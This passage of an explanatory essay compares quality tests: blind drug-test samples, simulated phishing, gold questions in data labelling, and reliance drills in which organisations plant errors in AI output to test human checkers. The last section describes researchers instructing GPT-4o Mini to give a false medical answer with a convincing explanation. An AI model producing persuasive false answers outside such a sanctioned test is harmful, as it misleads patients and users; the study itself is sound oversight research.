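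It also assumes that blank samples are as hard to analyse correctly as real ones. Blanks are a good test for contamination and mixed-up bottles, but a poor test of whether a laboratory mistakes a legal medicine for an illegal drug. The 1988 rule allowed but did not require employers to add substances that might confuse the analysis.

#### What they cost

The $3.15 million came from multiplying 1 per cent of 6.3 million tests by $50. One commenter objected that this ignored the quarterly maximum and the exemption for smaller employers, and the department revised the figure to $1,298,016.

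The new figure exactly matches the cost of blind samples if half of all covered employees took one test a year and employers added 1 per cent of blind samples at $50 each. The department estimates that 5,192,065 employees are covered, which implies 2.6 million tests a year, but the same document uses 6.3 million to estimate the cost of the new opioid tests. The department put its full calculation in a separate document, which may explain the difference. Either way, one $50 blind sample for every 100 real ones adds at most 50 cents to the cost of a drug test.

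In the proposal, the saving also offset 78 per cent of the $4.0 million that the new drug tests would cost, so the department could describe the net cost as negligible. In the final rule, after corrections to both figures, the saving offset only 23 per cent of $5.7 million, but the department still removed the duty.

It put no value on what blind samples might prevent. Yet the proposal said the opioid tests would be worth their cost if they prevented a single serious accident. Blind samples were cheaper, and a laboratory that misses a driver's drug use could also contribute to an accident.

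#### What remained

HHS inspects each laboratory twice a year and sends it performance samples every quarter. An employee who disputes a positive result can have the second bottle of their specimen tested at a different laboratory. HHS also argued that laboratories need a reputation for accuracy to stay in business.

These safeguards are substantial but leave gaps. HHS sends its quarterly samples to the laboratories, so the samples do not test the collection site or transport from it to the laboratory. The second bottle protects people whom a laboratory wrongly reports as drug users, but a driver whose drug use the laboratory misses has no reason to ask for another test. An employer would be unlikely to notice the missed drug use, so the mistake would do little damage to the laboratory's reputation. Blind samples containing drugs were one of the few ways for a customer to discover such mistakes.

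### Objections and replies

Of the 25 comments on blind samples, 15 supported removing the duty and 10 opposed removing it. Employers' groups and some testing-industry associations supported removal, and one employers' association said the duty affected only the largest companies in its industry. Trade unions and some organisations connected with laboratories opposed removal. The split roughly followed who paid and who benefited, although companies that made blind samples also commented and had sales to lose.

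More than one opponent pointed out that the department had said nothing about false negatives. The department called the concern "speculative", because no laboratory or manufacturer had supplied data showing that false negatives occurred. It added that any false negatives might come from badly made or out-of-date blind samples, and that keeping the duty would only produce more of those.

That reply is weak. The department had run the programme for decades and was better placed than its critics to collect the results. If a fifth of the 26,000 annual samples contained drugs, the department could have used those 5,200 or so samples to measure a miss rate of around 1 per cent to within about 0.3 percentage points. It may have had so much more to say about false positives because its 1988 rule gave employers detailed instructions for dealing with them, but only a general duty to investigate other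 errors.

Some opponents argued that blind samples kept laboratories careful in the same way that random drug tests deter employees. The department answered that HHS oversight would continue, and that losing a "relatively small number" of tests was unlikely to make laboratories relax. The number was small because the department had already cut the share of blind samples from 3 per cent to 1. It said that cut had caused "no known ill effects", but the cut also left fewer blind samples with which to detect any. And a laboratory that knows 1 sample in 100 is a test still has a reason to treat every sample carefully, but it loses that reason when the share falls to zero.

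Elsewhere in the same rule, HHS gave deterrence more weight. It had decided to keep testing for MDA, a drug related to ecstasy, because the tests were "warranted in a deterrent program", although few people tested positive. It dropped a similar drug, MDEA, because it considered positive results too rare. For MDA, the department accepted that a test can be useful even when it seldom finds anything, but it did not apply this reasoning to checks on laboratories.

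Another objection was that laboratories were about to start testing transport workers for four more opioids, none of which the 25-year record covered. The department did not address this directly in its reply on blind samples. In its cost analysis, it noted that laboratories already tested for one or more of the drugs for other customers, and that HHS required each laboratory to analyse three sets of performance samples before starting. This is reasonable reassurance about the chemistry, but keeping blind samples for the new drugs alone, for a year or two, would have tested the rest of the process at little cost.

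One commenter warned that budget cuts at HHS could weaken its inspections. The department answered only that HHS oversight was rigorous, which did not address future cuts. After the change, any such cut would weaken the main remaining check, and transport employers would no longer be sending blind samples that could reveal the effect.

### What a long run of correct results shows

The record is good evidence that false positives were rare while employers were sending blind samples, but the department used it to predict what would happen after they stopped. Laboratories might have been just as accurate without the samples, or they might have been accurate partly because any bottle could be a test. Either would produce the same clean record, so another 25 years of it would not have shown which was true.

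The department could have tested the effect of removing the duty by ending it for a random half of the laboratories, keeping it for the other half, and comparing their results on the HHS quarterly samples. With only about 27 laboratories and so few errors, such a trial might have detected only a large fall in accuracy. It would have been easier to compare how often a second bottle failed to confirm a positive result before and after the cut in 2001, because laboratories already had to report those failures. The department's published reasons for the removal include neither comparison.

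The duty had little legal protection because it existed only in the department's own regulation. In 1991 Congress had ordered the department to follow HHS on which drugs to test for, so it could not drop a drug to save employers money. The same law required it to use HHS-certified laboratories but did not mention blind samples, and the department published the final rule removing them less than ten months after proposing it. The department still had to give its reasons in public and answer objections, which Houston's laboratory did not have to do when its targets fell.

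### Federal employees

The 2017 rule changed only Part 40. Federal agencies that test their own staff follow the HHS guidelines directly. In 1988 those guidelines required the agencies to send blind samples, at rates that the department initially copied. The 2017 rule does not show whether HHS still requires blind samples in 2026.

The answer also matters for transport workers, because the same certified laboratories can serve both groups. In 1988, the department excused smaller employers from sending blind samples, partly because it assumed that most laboratories would receive them from a federal agency or another large customer. If agencies still send them, laboratories still undergo some blind testing. But since 2018 the department's rule has not required any transport employer to send blind samples, and commenters had warned the department by 1989 that a laboratory might take less care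 with samples from a customer known to send no blind ones.

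## Simulated phishing emails: tests that companies keep paying for

The US Department of Transportation stopped testing laboratories with blind samples partly because the laboratories had made so few mistakes on them. Companies keep buying simulated phishing tests even though office workers often fail them and the training that follows barely helps.

Phishing is email fraud in which a message that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or a delivery firm persuades someone to open a harmful file or type a password into a fake website. In a simulated campaign, the employer sends its staff a harmless imitation, and software records who clicks the link, enters a password or reports the email. Anyone who clicks usually sees a web page that explains the test and points out the warning signs. Researchers call this embedded training.

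The operators here are everyone with a work email account, and watching for fraud is a small part of their job. UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and its filter blocks half of them, according to HealthTech Magazine's *Out Phishing* (2025). That leaves about 650 emails per employee, so one simulated email a month is a test share of 0.15 per cent. The magazine estimates that even a 99.9 per cent effective filter would let through 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month. On those figures, planted and real phishing together make up about 1 in 400 delivered emails, which is probably still too few to reduce the prevalence effect much.

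### What one company spent before it started

Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees as it chose a supplier. They call it TruckCorp. One researcher worked in its information security division for five months and kept a log of who did what. By a conservative estimate, the choice took 1,794.5 hours of staff time:

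| Who | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Project team | 1,566 | €46,980 |
| Senior managers, team leads and security officers | 55 | €2,615 |
| Staff who tried out the products | 37.5 | €1,125 |
| Data protection, legal and compliance | 26 | €800 |
| Mail and network administrators | 19 | €475 |
| Help desk | 9 | €135 |
| Works council | 5 | €125 |
| Everyone else | 77 | €1,990 |
| Total | 1,794.5 | €54,245 |

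The works council, which represents employees, needed only five hours to understand and approve the plan, but some other colleagues disliked the idea of "attacking" fellow employees. The project team eventually agreed not to send emails that promised bonuses or imitated new data protection policies.

The administrators spent most of their hours exempting the test emails from security controls. TruckCorp's filters would have stopped the supplier's emails, so the company had to change the sender addresses and adjust its firewall. An exempted email tests only the reader, much as a projected image of a gun tests only the airport screener. Exemptions can also go wrong. In a trial at UC San Diego Health, faulty settings sent nearly all of one group's test emails to quarantine in each of two months. In two other months, Microsoft's software opened some of the links to check them, and the researchers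 had to remove those clicks from the data.

TruckCorp had already abandoned its first attempt because of the help-desk work. That trial, with about 500 people, produced about 500 support tickets a month. For a campaign covering 22,500 people, one manager expected perhaps 10,000 tickets. At five minutes per ticket and €15 an hour for help-desk staff, these would take about 830 hours and cost about €12,500. The wages are modest, but the work falls on a few people who also have to handle everyone's other IT problems.

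The table leaves out the price of the product, which Brunken and colleagues describe as a high five-figure sum in one place and a six-figure sum in another. If it was about €100,000, TruckCorp paid a little over €3 per employee. The table also leaves out the time employees spend on the emails. If 30,000 employees each spend ten seconds on one simulated email a month, the total is 1,000 hours a year.

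### Does the training work?

Lab studies had mostly found that embedded training, which shows people a training page when they fall for a simulated phishing email, helps. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested it on 14,733 employees of a large company between July 2019 and October 2020. Every employee received eight simulated emails in random order, but only half of the employees got the training. The trained employees clicked more often than the rest, 3,593 times compared with 3,087, or about 6.1 per cent of the emails sent to them compared with 5.2 per cent.

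One possible reason the training made people click more is that they felt protected. In a survey afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is a guess, because only 151 people completed the survey. The page was also voluntary, so the experiment has no bearing on compulsory courses.

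The trial at UC San Diego Health was larger, and training did slightly better in it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight monthly campaigns with 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital group randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking. Across ten different emails, trained employees clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. Employees who had recently finished their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had finished it long before.

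More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on later simulated phishing emails than those who saw one without finishing it. This may be because they learned something or because they were more careful to begin with.

In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested two kinds of training, a lecture and a lecture with exercises, on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Neither had a significant effect on how often employees clicked on or reported simulated phishing emails.

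The 1.7-point difference gives little protection, because one click can be enough for an attack to succeed. In the hospital trial, an average of 13.8 per cent of untrained and 12.1 per cent of trained employees clicked. At those rates, if an attacker emails 20 people who decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 95 to 92 per cent.

But the control groups in all three experiments received simulated emails too, so the experiments measured what a lesson adds to a test and cannot show whether the tests themselves keep people alert. Ho and colleagues report that a later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training, but no more than from an email warning of consequences for failing again. If a reminder works as well as a lesson, simulated emails may also help keep people alert by reminding them of the risk. A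 company could find out by sending no simulated emails to a random group of employees for a year, and then sending everybody the same one.

### What a click rate measures

In the airport tests, a screener either reports the gun or misses it. Simulated phishing emails are harder to score because many recipients neither click nor report. Participants in Lain and colleagues' experiment clicked on 5.7 per cent of the simulated emails and reported 9.4 per cent. For the remaining 85 per cent or so, nobody can tell whether the recipient recognised a fraud, ignored a dull message or never saw it, so a low click rate does not imply a high hit rate.

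Simulated phishing is also a poor way to judge individuals. At one email a month, an employee would need more than eight years to take the 100 tests that Buser and colleagues recommend for airport screeners. At UC San Diego Health, 25.9 per cent of employees clicked at least twice in eight months, which is about the share that luck alone would have produced if everyone had been equally likely to click. Some employees were more likely to click than others, since 3.5 per cent clicked four times or more, compared with the 1 per cent or so that luck would produce.

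Even an honest analyst can get the wrong answer from a company's records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not clicked. The training page shown after a click might have backfired, or some people might click more than others. The researchers ran five statistical models on the same data. In one, clicking and seeing the page appeared to make people 9 percentage points less likely to click next time, while in another it appeared to make them 12 points more likely.

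Hydari and colleagues reject the first result as a known statistical artefact and estimate that the true effect is an increase in clicking of 1.4 to 7.1 points. They attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. Because everyone who clicked saw a training page, they cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click, so the randomised trials are better evidence on training.

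### Staff who report suspicious emails

The strongest results concern reporting. The company Lain and colleagues studied gave about 21,000 people, including the participants, a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The security team could then delete the other copies. Reporting also works better when an attacker targets more people, while preventing every click gets harder.

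Employees kept reporting emails throughout the 15 months, and those who were told that a report was correct later reported more. Lain and colleagues give the accuracy of reports as 68 per cent, but that includes the planted emails. Of the 7,191 other emails reported, about half were harmless, a third were spam, and only about 18 per cent were malicious. Software sorted most of them, leaving staff about 1.5 a day to examine. TruckCorp's first campaign had no such sorting, which may be why it overwhelmed the help desk.

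The reports were still worth having. In the last five months, they included 918 reports of real phishing, which pointed to 252 larger campaigns.

The experiment does not support the idea that simulated emails encourage people to report real ones. Participants reported about 0.23 emails each that were not part of the test, while the 6,300 colleagues who had the reporting button but were outside the experiment reported about 0.65 each. However, the experiment was not designed for this comparison, and those colleagues may simply have received more email.

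CREST's *Phishing Your Staff* warns that people who fear punishment may not report security incidents. CREST's laboratory study found that simulated phishing had some training benefit but that certain kinds could harm people's psychological wellbeing.

### Why companies keep paying

TruckCorp dropped its first simulated phishing campaign and then spent 14 months choosing another. Criminals had got into its systems over Christmas 2019 after an employee opened a phishing email, and its leaders ordered regular simulations for everyone. Customers and ISO 27001 auditors also wanted proof of staff training, and part of the company had to meet that international security standard. Someone on the exhausted project team suggested, "Let's just stop doing this." The team carried on, although no supplier met all its requirements.

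Many rules and guidelines give companies reason to keep running simulated phishing tests. Rozema and Davis list American health privacy law and the payment card industry's standard, both of which require security training. Those rules do not necessarily require fake emails, but other guidance recommends them. A companion standard to ISO 27001 suggests simulations to check that training has worked, and the US health department advises medium and large healthcare organisations to run them every month. No single body could end simulated phishing the way the Department of Transportation ended blind urine samples.

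The evidence on insurers is thinner. Ho and colleagues name insurance guidelines as one reason organisations train their staff, and a University of California programme to reduce insurance losses helped to fund their study. If an insurer's application form asks whether a company tests its staff, the company has a good reason to keep testing them. But the question doesn't improve the tests unless the insurer also asks how hard the emails are to spot.

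Suppliers can sell simulated phishing cheaply because they can write one email and send it to thousands of people at hundreds of companies, whereas the Houston crime laboratory has to make each mock case by hand. Some people now propose copying the suppliers' business model to test those who check AI systems. TruckCorp's suppliers also offered a lower price for simulations and training courses together, so the company ended up with a fourth training platform.

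Simulated phishing also gives the buyer click rates. TruckCorp's security staff hoped to use these to identify which sites needed help and to persuade senior managers to increase their budget. A falling click rate gives a security department a result to present, since it cannot present attacks that never happened.

Unlike a checkpoint manager, a security department benefits from its own tests. It gets the certificate and the click rate, while much of the staff time comes from the help desk, the lawyers and everyone with an email account. This arrangement may well matter more than the price of the tests.

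### Lower click rates from easier emails

The choice of email affects the click rate far more than training does. These are six of the ten emails in the hospital trial:

| Subject of the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Holiday policy | 30.8% |

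A company that sent the bottom three emails in spring and the top three in autumn could report that its average click rate had fallen from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent, even if its staff had learned nothing.

A smaller change would be harder to notice. Rozema and Davis graded their emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards institute NIST. It counts the visible warning signs, such as spelling mistakes and odd links, and rates how well the message fits the recipient's normal work. An email with few warning signs and a familiar subject is hard. Staff clicked on 7 per cent of the easy emails and 15 per cent of the hard ones. If w is the share of easy emails in a campaign that uses only these two kinds:

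click rate = w × 7% + (1 − w) × 15%

Raising w from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the click rate from 11 to 8.6 per cent, a bigger improvement than the hospital group got from training.

Reasonable decisions to spare staff together make phishing tests easier and improve the figures, even when nobody cheats. Familiar testers had the same effect at American airports. TruckCorp ruled out fake bonuses and fake internal policies out of consideration for its staff, although the holiday and dress-code emails at the hospital group suggest that such messages fool the most people. The company that Lain and colleagues studied cancelled a simulated email from the chief executive because it caused confusion. Criminals do not spare staff in this way, and language models now help them write personal messages without the old spelling mistakes.

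A company can avoid fooling itself by using the same mix of easy and hard emails each year, or by reporting the results for each separately.

### The defenders' reply

Scott Currie, the head of information security at UC San Diego Health, still relies on training alongside technology, because some malicious emails will always get past the filter. If 15,000 a month get through and training cuts the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, it prevents about 255 clicks a month. Most clicks do no damage, but if the training costs little, preventing a few serious ones could pay for it.

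Ho and colleagues would rather spend the money on technical protection, such as password managers that won't fill in a password on the wrong site. Lain and colleagues found that a short warning above a suspicious email cut clicks by 64 per cent. That figure may overstate the benefit of warnings, since the company put them only on its simulated emails and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, it is far larger than the effect of training.

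Other defenders blame the way companies run their programmes. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking almost disappeared when the training page appealed to emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report. The finding is based on just 17 emails and pages, so something else about those campaigns may explain it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations through a year of tests and compulsory training, starting with a round of emails sent before the training. Comparing later results with that first round can make training look more effective than it is if the later emails are easier.

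Some suppliers have accepted much of the criticism. Phished welcomed the hospital trial in *Traditional Phishing Training Doesn't Work* and argued for a broader kind of training, which it sells. Hoxhunt's *How to Run a Phishing Simulation Test* recommends judging a programme by how many people report an email and how quickly. In *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), three experts discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour and why companies need more meaningful measures.

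The reporting rate would be a better measure, because reports help to stop real attacks, but it would still depend on how difficult the simulated email was. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, 2,538 people reported one simulated email and only 832 reported another, so a company could triple its reporting rate by choosing the right email.

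## Paid data labelling: test questions among the tasks

People who label data mark pedestrians in photographs, sort customer reviews or grade the answers of AI models. They often earn a set amount per answer, so buyers pay extra for every test question. A simulated phishing email adds nothing to the wage bill, because office workers earn the same salary whatever is in their inbox. Buyers check labellers' work with *gold questions*, ordinary-looking items whose correct answers they already know. A gold question need not contain an error, so platforms score workers on how many answers they get right, not on how many errors they catch.

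### How platforms use gold questions

At Appen, a large labelling company, a new worker starts with a quiz made up entirely of test questions. Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode* states that anyone who fails gets no pay and can never work on that job. After the quiz, each page of up to 19 items includes one test question, so on a page of ten, 10 per cent of the items are tests. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, if a worker's accuracy drops below the buyer's minimum, Appen removes the worker, discards their answers and has someone else redo the work.

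Workers never see the same gold question twice, so they can run out. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 for each job. If each page has ten items, the quiz uses ten gold questions and each later page uses one, so a worker can label 810 ordinary items before using up 100 gold questions. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that lets people continue after they run out. This keeps the job moving, but the workers who label the most items are no longer tested from that point.

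The share of tasks that are tests varies widely. In 2023 Toloka, another labelling platform, described 30 per cent as a good share for at least some kinds of job, but warned that more tests make labelling more expensive. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from research on estimating quantities such as prices, that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels would get 10 test questions, and one who provides 10,000 would get 100, or about 1 per cent. So low a share may be enough to measure a worker's performance, but it gives an experienced worker less reason to stay careful.

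### The price of a label

Suppose a buyer pays 10 cents for every answer, including answers to gold questions. Leaving aside the fixed cost of making the tests, the price of a usable label at test share s is:

price = 10 cents ÷ (1 − s)

| Arrangement | Paid answers per usable label | Price per label |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, no tests | 1 | 10.0 cents |
| One worker, 5% test share | 1.05 | 10.5 cents |
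| One worker, 10% test share | 1.11 | 11.1 cents |
| Two workers per item | 2 | 20.0 cents |
| Three workers per item | 3 | 30.0 cents |

Gold questions are much cheaper than a second opinion, but they address a different problem. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, four workers in five get 95 per cent of them right, and the fifth guesses. Without checks, 86 per cent of the labels are correct. If gold questions removed every guesser, 95 per cent would be correct, at 11.1 cents per item. A majority vote of three workers, with the guessers still included, would be almost as accurate but cost 30 cents per item.

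If every worker gets 90 per cent of answers right, the buyer has nobody to remove, so gold questions improve accuracy only if they make people more careful. A majority vote of three such workers raises accuracy to 97 per cent. The buyer can get the same accuracy for an average of 21.8 cents by asking a third worker only when the first two disagree.

Gold questions also take time to expose a guesser. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions, required workers to get at least 70 per cent of them right. In a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions, about 17 per cent of guessers would reach that score by luck. With 20 questions, about 6 per cent would.

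Gold questions can cost more than their number suggests, because each one goes to many workers. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, analysed a job in which 230 workers gave 76,183 answers to 13,371 questions. Only 4.3 per cent of the questions were gold, but if each ordinary question received five answers, gold questions took up about 16 per cent of all the answers. At that share, a buyer paying 10 cents per answer spends 11.9 cents for each answer to an ordinary question.

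Writing the gold questions also costs money. If each takes $2 of an expert's time, 100 of them add 2 cents to the price of each of 10,000 labels, which is more than a 10 per cent test share adds. Specialist work costs far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. At that rate, a label that takes half an hour costs $200, and a 10 per cent test share adds $22. If two lawyers have to agree on each gold answer, 100 gold questions cost $40,000 to make.

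### Cheap questions and repeated ones

In 2011 Oleson and colleagues showed how software could make gold questions from a few handmade examples. For a job checking business listings, software could change one digit of the phone number in a correct listing. This lowers the cost of each question, but Checco and colleagues point out that generated questions can still be recognisable.

Gold questions are expensive, but if a buyer uses only a few, workers learn to recognise the repeated ones. No worker sees the same question twice, but workers on the same job see the same small set and can tell each other what they saw. Checco and colleagues used the records of two real jobs to simulate workers who shared this information and took care only over questions they believed to be gold. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70 per cent pass mark, while the time workers spent fell by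 half in one job and by up to four-fifths in the other. The simulation assumed that every worker took part; if only one in ten had, the time saved would have been negligible.

Real people behaved better in an experiment with 244 workers. Checco and colleagues told some of them which questions were gold, and these workers spent longer on the gold questions without neglecting the rest. Their average accuracy per page was 87 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for workers who weren't told. Checco and colleagues suggest that the job was less stressful for workers who knew which questions were tests. But the job was short and the workers knew they were in an experiment, so the result may not hold for someone who labels data all day under time pressure.

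Appen lets buyers hide the answers to gold questions so that workers cannot share them, but then nobody learns from a mistake.

Gold questions also tend to become easier. Appen pauses a job if too many workers miss and contest them, and the buyer can restart it by correcting or removing the disputed ones. *SemStyle* reports removing or revising questions that workers kept getting wrong, and adding items on which all three labellers had agreed. Correcting or removing a question that everyone misses is sensible, because its recorded answer may be wrong. But these changes also remove hard questions and add easy ones, so workers' scores on the gold questions overstate their accuracy on the rest of the job.

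### Agreement instead of known answers

Workers' agreement with one another can reveal their accuracy without any gold questions. Suppose two workers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree on 82 per cent of items, and the buyer assumes they do better than chance, the buyer can calculate that p is 0.9 without knowing any of the correct answers.

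The 1979 Dawid–Skene model extends the idea to many workers of different ability. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on using AI models to check compliance with accounting standards, describes how the model estimates each worker's tendency to confuse one answer with another. The calculation can begin with a majority vote. It scores each worker against the result, gives better workers more weight, works out the likely answers again, and repeats until little changes. For yes-or-no questions, a worker's weight is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the worker is right. A worker who is right 95 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.4, so one worker at 95 per cent can outvote seven at 60 per cent.

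All this depends on workers making different mistakes. If they misread an instruction in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. If three workers copy their answers from the same AI tool, and it is right 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on everything. The formula will give an accuracy of 100 per cent, and the buyer will have paid 30 cents for a label that is only 80 per cent likely to be correct.

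Replacing the workers with several AI models does not solve the problem. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that models from different companies can make the same errors. It suggests varying the models and prompts, and adding occasional human checks.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes methods that use experts' labels for a small random sample to correct an estimate for the whole dataset. Suppose an AI model marks 30 per cent of 100,000 reviews as complaints. Experts read a random sample of 500 reviews and find that 25 per cent are complaints, while the model had marked 29 per cent of the same sample. The model overcounts by 4 percentage points, so the corrected figure for the whole dataset is 26 per cent. Because the sample is random, the correction works even if nobody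 understands the pattern of the model's errors, and the sample includes hard items that a buyer would leave out of a set of gold questions. But the method needs new expert labels for every dataset, and it does not show which individual labels are wrong.

### Workers who answer with AI

In 2023, researchers in Switzerland estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI models to do a writing task. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* quotes the higher figure. Workers had good reason to use AI. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites another study from that year in which ChatGPT labelled text about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the cost. AI models have improved greatly since.

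Gold questions cannot detect workers who copy answers from an AI tool unless the tool gets those questions wrong. If the buyer just wants correct labels, the only harm may be overpaying for them. But a buyer who hires people to find an AI model's mistakes will miss those mistakes if the workers copy from the same model. The buyer can add gold questions that current AI tools get wrong, but these become harder to find as the tools improve.

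Much of the simple labelling work has moved elsewhere. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its page *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports that AI companies now tend to use suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which provide vetted experts for difficult judgements.

In that kind of work, the buyer's answer may be wrong or a matter of opinion. A business expert who had worked for Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, told the American trade union CWA that someone without business expertise had marked their work down. An appeal process matters more here than in simple labelling. Appen lets workers contest a gold question. If the buyer changes the answer, workers' scores change too, and those removed from the job because of that question can return.

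### Who pays for test time

The prices in the table are based on the buyer paying for every test answer, but workers often take entry tests unpaid. In CWA's 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, 53 per cent said they received no pay for qualification tests. Twenty-six per cent said they received no pay for training, rising to 56 per cent among independent contractors. A union survey may attract people with grievances, but some test time is unpaid under Appen's own rules.

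AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker who spent 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid training hours at Outlier. At the starting rate of $15 an hour, that works out at $11.25 an hour across all 48 hours.

A platform that doesn't pay applicants to take its entry tests has little reason to keep them short. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, says it accepts 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. If its automated video interview takes 20 minutes, applicants spend 17 to 33 hours on interviews for each person accepted. Such platforms have an incentive to test too much, the opposite of the incentive airports had.

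Workers have begun to challenge unpaid time in court. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes the class actions the firm filed in California against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025. Both suits allege that the companies wrongly treated workers as independent contractors and failed to pay them for training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) also covers the Surge AI case. Morse's *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (July 2026) reports a similar suit on behalf of thousands of college students and others. If such cases led courts to require pay for entry tests as well, platforms would have a reason to shorten those tests.

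### Why buyers keep the tests

Buyers of labels keep using gold questions partly because the questions quickly pay for themselves. In the example with one guesser in five, making 10 per cent of the tasks tests adds $111 to the cost of 10,000 usable labels, and writing 100 gold questions costs $200. The buyer spends $311 to avoid up to 900 wrong labels, or about 35 cents each. If a wrong label costs $2, the tests can save almost six times what they cost.

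Where errors are this common, a buyer could also recheck finished work, but an expert who rechecks 50 answers from each of 230 workers makes 11,500 checks. An expert has to answer a gold question only once, and software can then use that answer to score every worker.

The buyer also both pays for the tests and benefits from them. A labelling buyer can inspect a hundred labels on the day they arrive, and may see an AI model trained on them perform badly, whereas a checkpoint manager who cuts tests may never learn what screeners missed. Test results also determine who gets work and pay, so a buyer who dropped the tests would need another way to keep out workers who guess.

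These incentives are weaker for expert work. A buyer who cannot tell a good legal answer from a plausible bad one will not notice bad labels quickly, and may not notice bad test questions either.

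## People who check the work of AI systems

Data labellers supply answers that an AI system learns from. Other people now check the work an AI system produces, such as a draft email, a diagnosis or a computer program. They are often the last safeguard before the work reaches a patient or a customer. Yet there is no public record of any organisation routinely planting errors in AI output to test the staff who check it. Researchers have published detailed proposals for such tests and run similar ones as experiments.

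### How a reliance drill works

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) introduces the reliance drill. An organisation deliberately makes a real AI system perform worse, then watches whether a user follows its advice on a problem the user would have solved better alone. The paper calls users who do so over-reliant.

Organisations that run planted-error drills also need to know how well their staff do unaided, which is easy to overlook. If a doctor misses a planted error that few doctors would notice even without AI, the miss shows a limit of skill and is little evidence of how much the doctor trusts the AI. As AI systems improve, people will do better alone on fewer problems, so drills will need increasingly artificial mistakes.

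The organiser can plant an error by editing the AI's answer by hand or by instructing the system to get it wrong. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer a medical exam question falsely and give a short, convincing explanation. The model attributed a patient's heart sounds to a narrowed valve, although without the instruction it usually named the correct condition, a hole in the heart. Making errors this way takes almost no time, whereas the Houston crime laboratory spends over an hour making each mock case. But somebody still has to confirm that each answer is wrong, and deliberate errors may not resemble the ones the system makes by accident.

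Hunter and colleagues set out five steps and applied them to doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients:

| Step | In general | Emails to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide how to impair the AI | Choose a mistake that matters but is not obvious | Add a small medical inaccuracy to the draft |
| 2. Assess the risk | Weigh realism against possible harm | Block outgoing emails during the drill and let doctors suspend drills when a reply is urgent |
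| 3. Run the drill | Show the altered output without warning | Alter about one draft in 1,000 and flag any doctor who tries to send it |
| 4. Monitor harm | Undo any damage and watch for anxiety or excessive distrust | Explain afterwards that the AI makes mistakes but is still useful |
| 5. Correct over-reliance | Start with a warning, then move to training or changes in the workflow | Tell the doctor immediately, and consider a course if many doctors fail |

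They would confine drills in nuclear command and control to a training environment, because misleading a user during live work there is always too dangerous.

Planting an error in one draft in 1,000 gives too few results for most purposes. A doctor who approves 50 drafts a day for 220 days a year would face 11 drills. Even a doctor who caught all 11 could still be missing almost a quarter of such errors, and collecting 100 results would take nine years. At one draft in 100, the same doctor would face 110 drills a year. If each took a minute, they would take less than two hours a year in total, so time is no great obstacle to testing people on short items.

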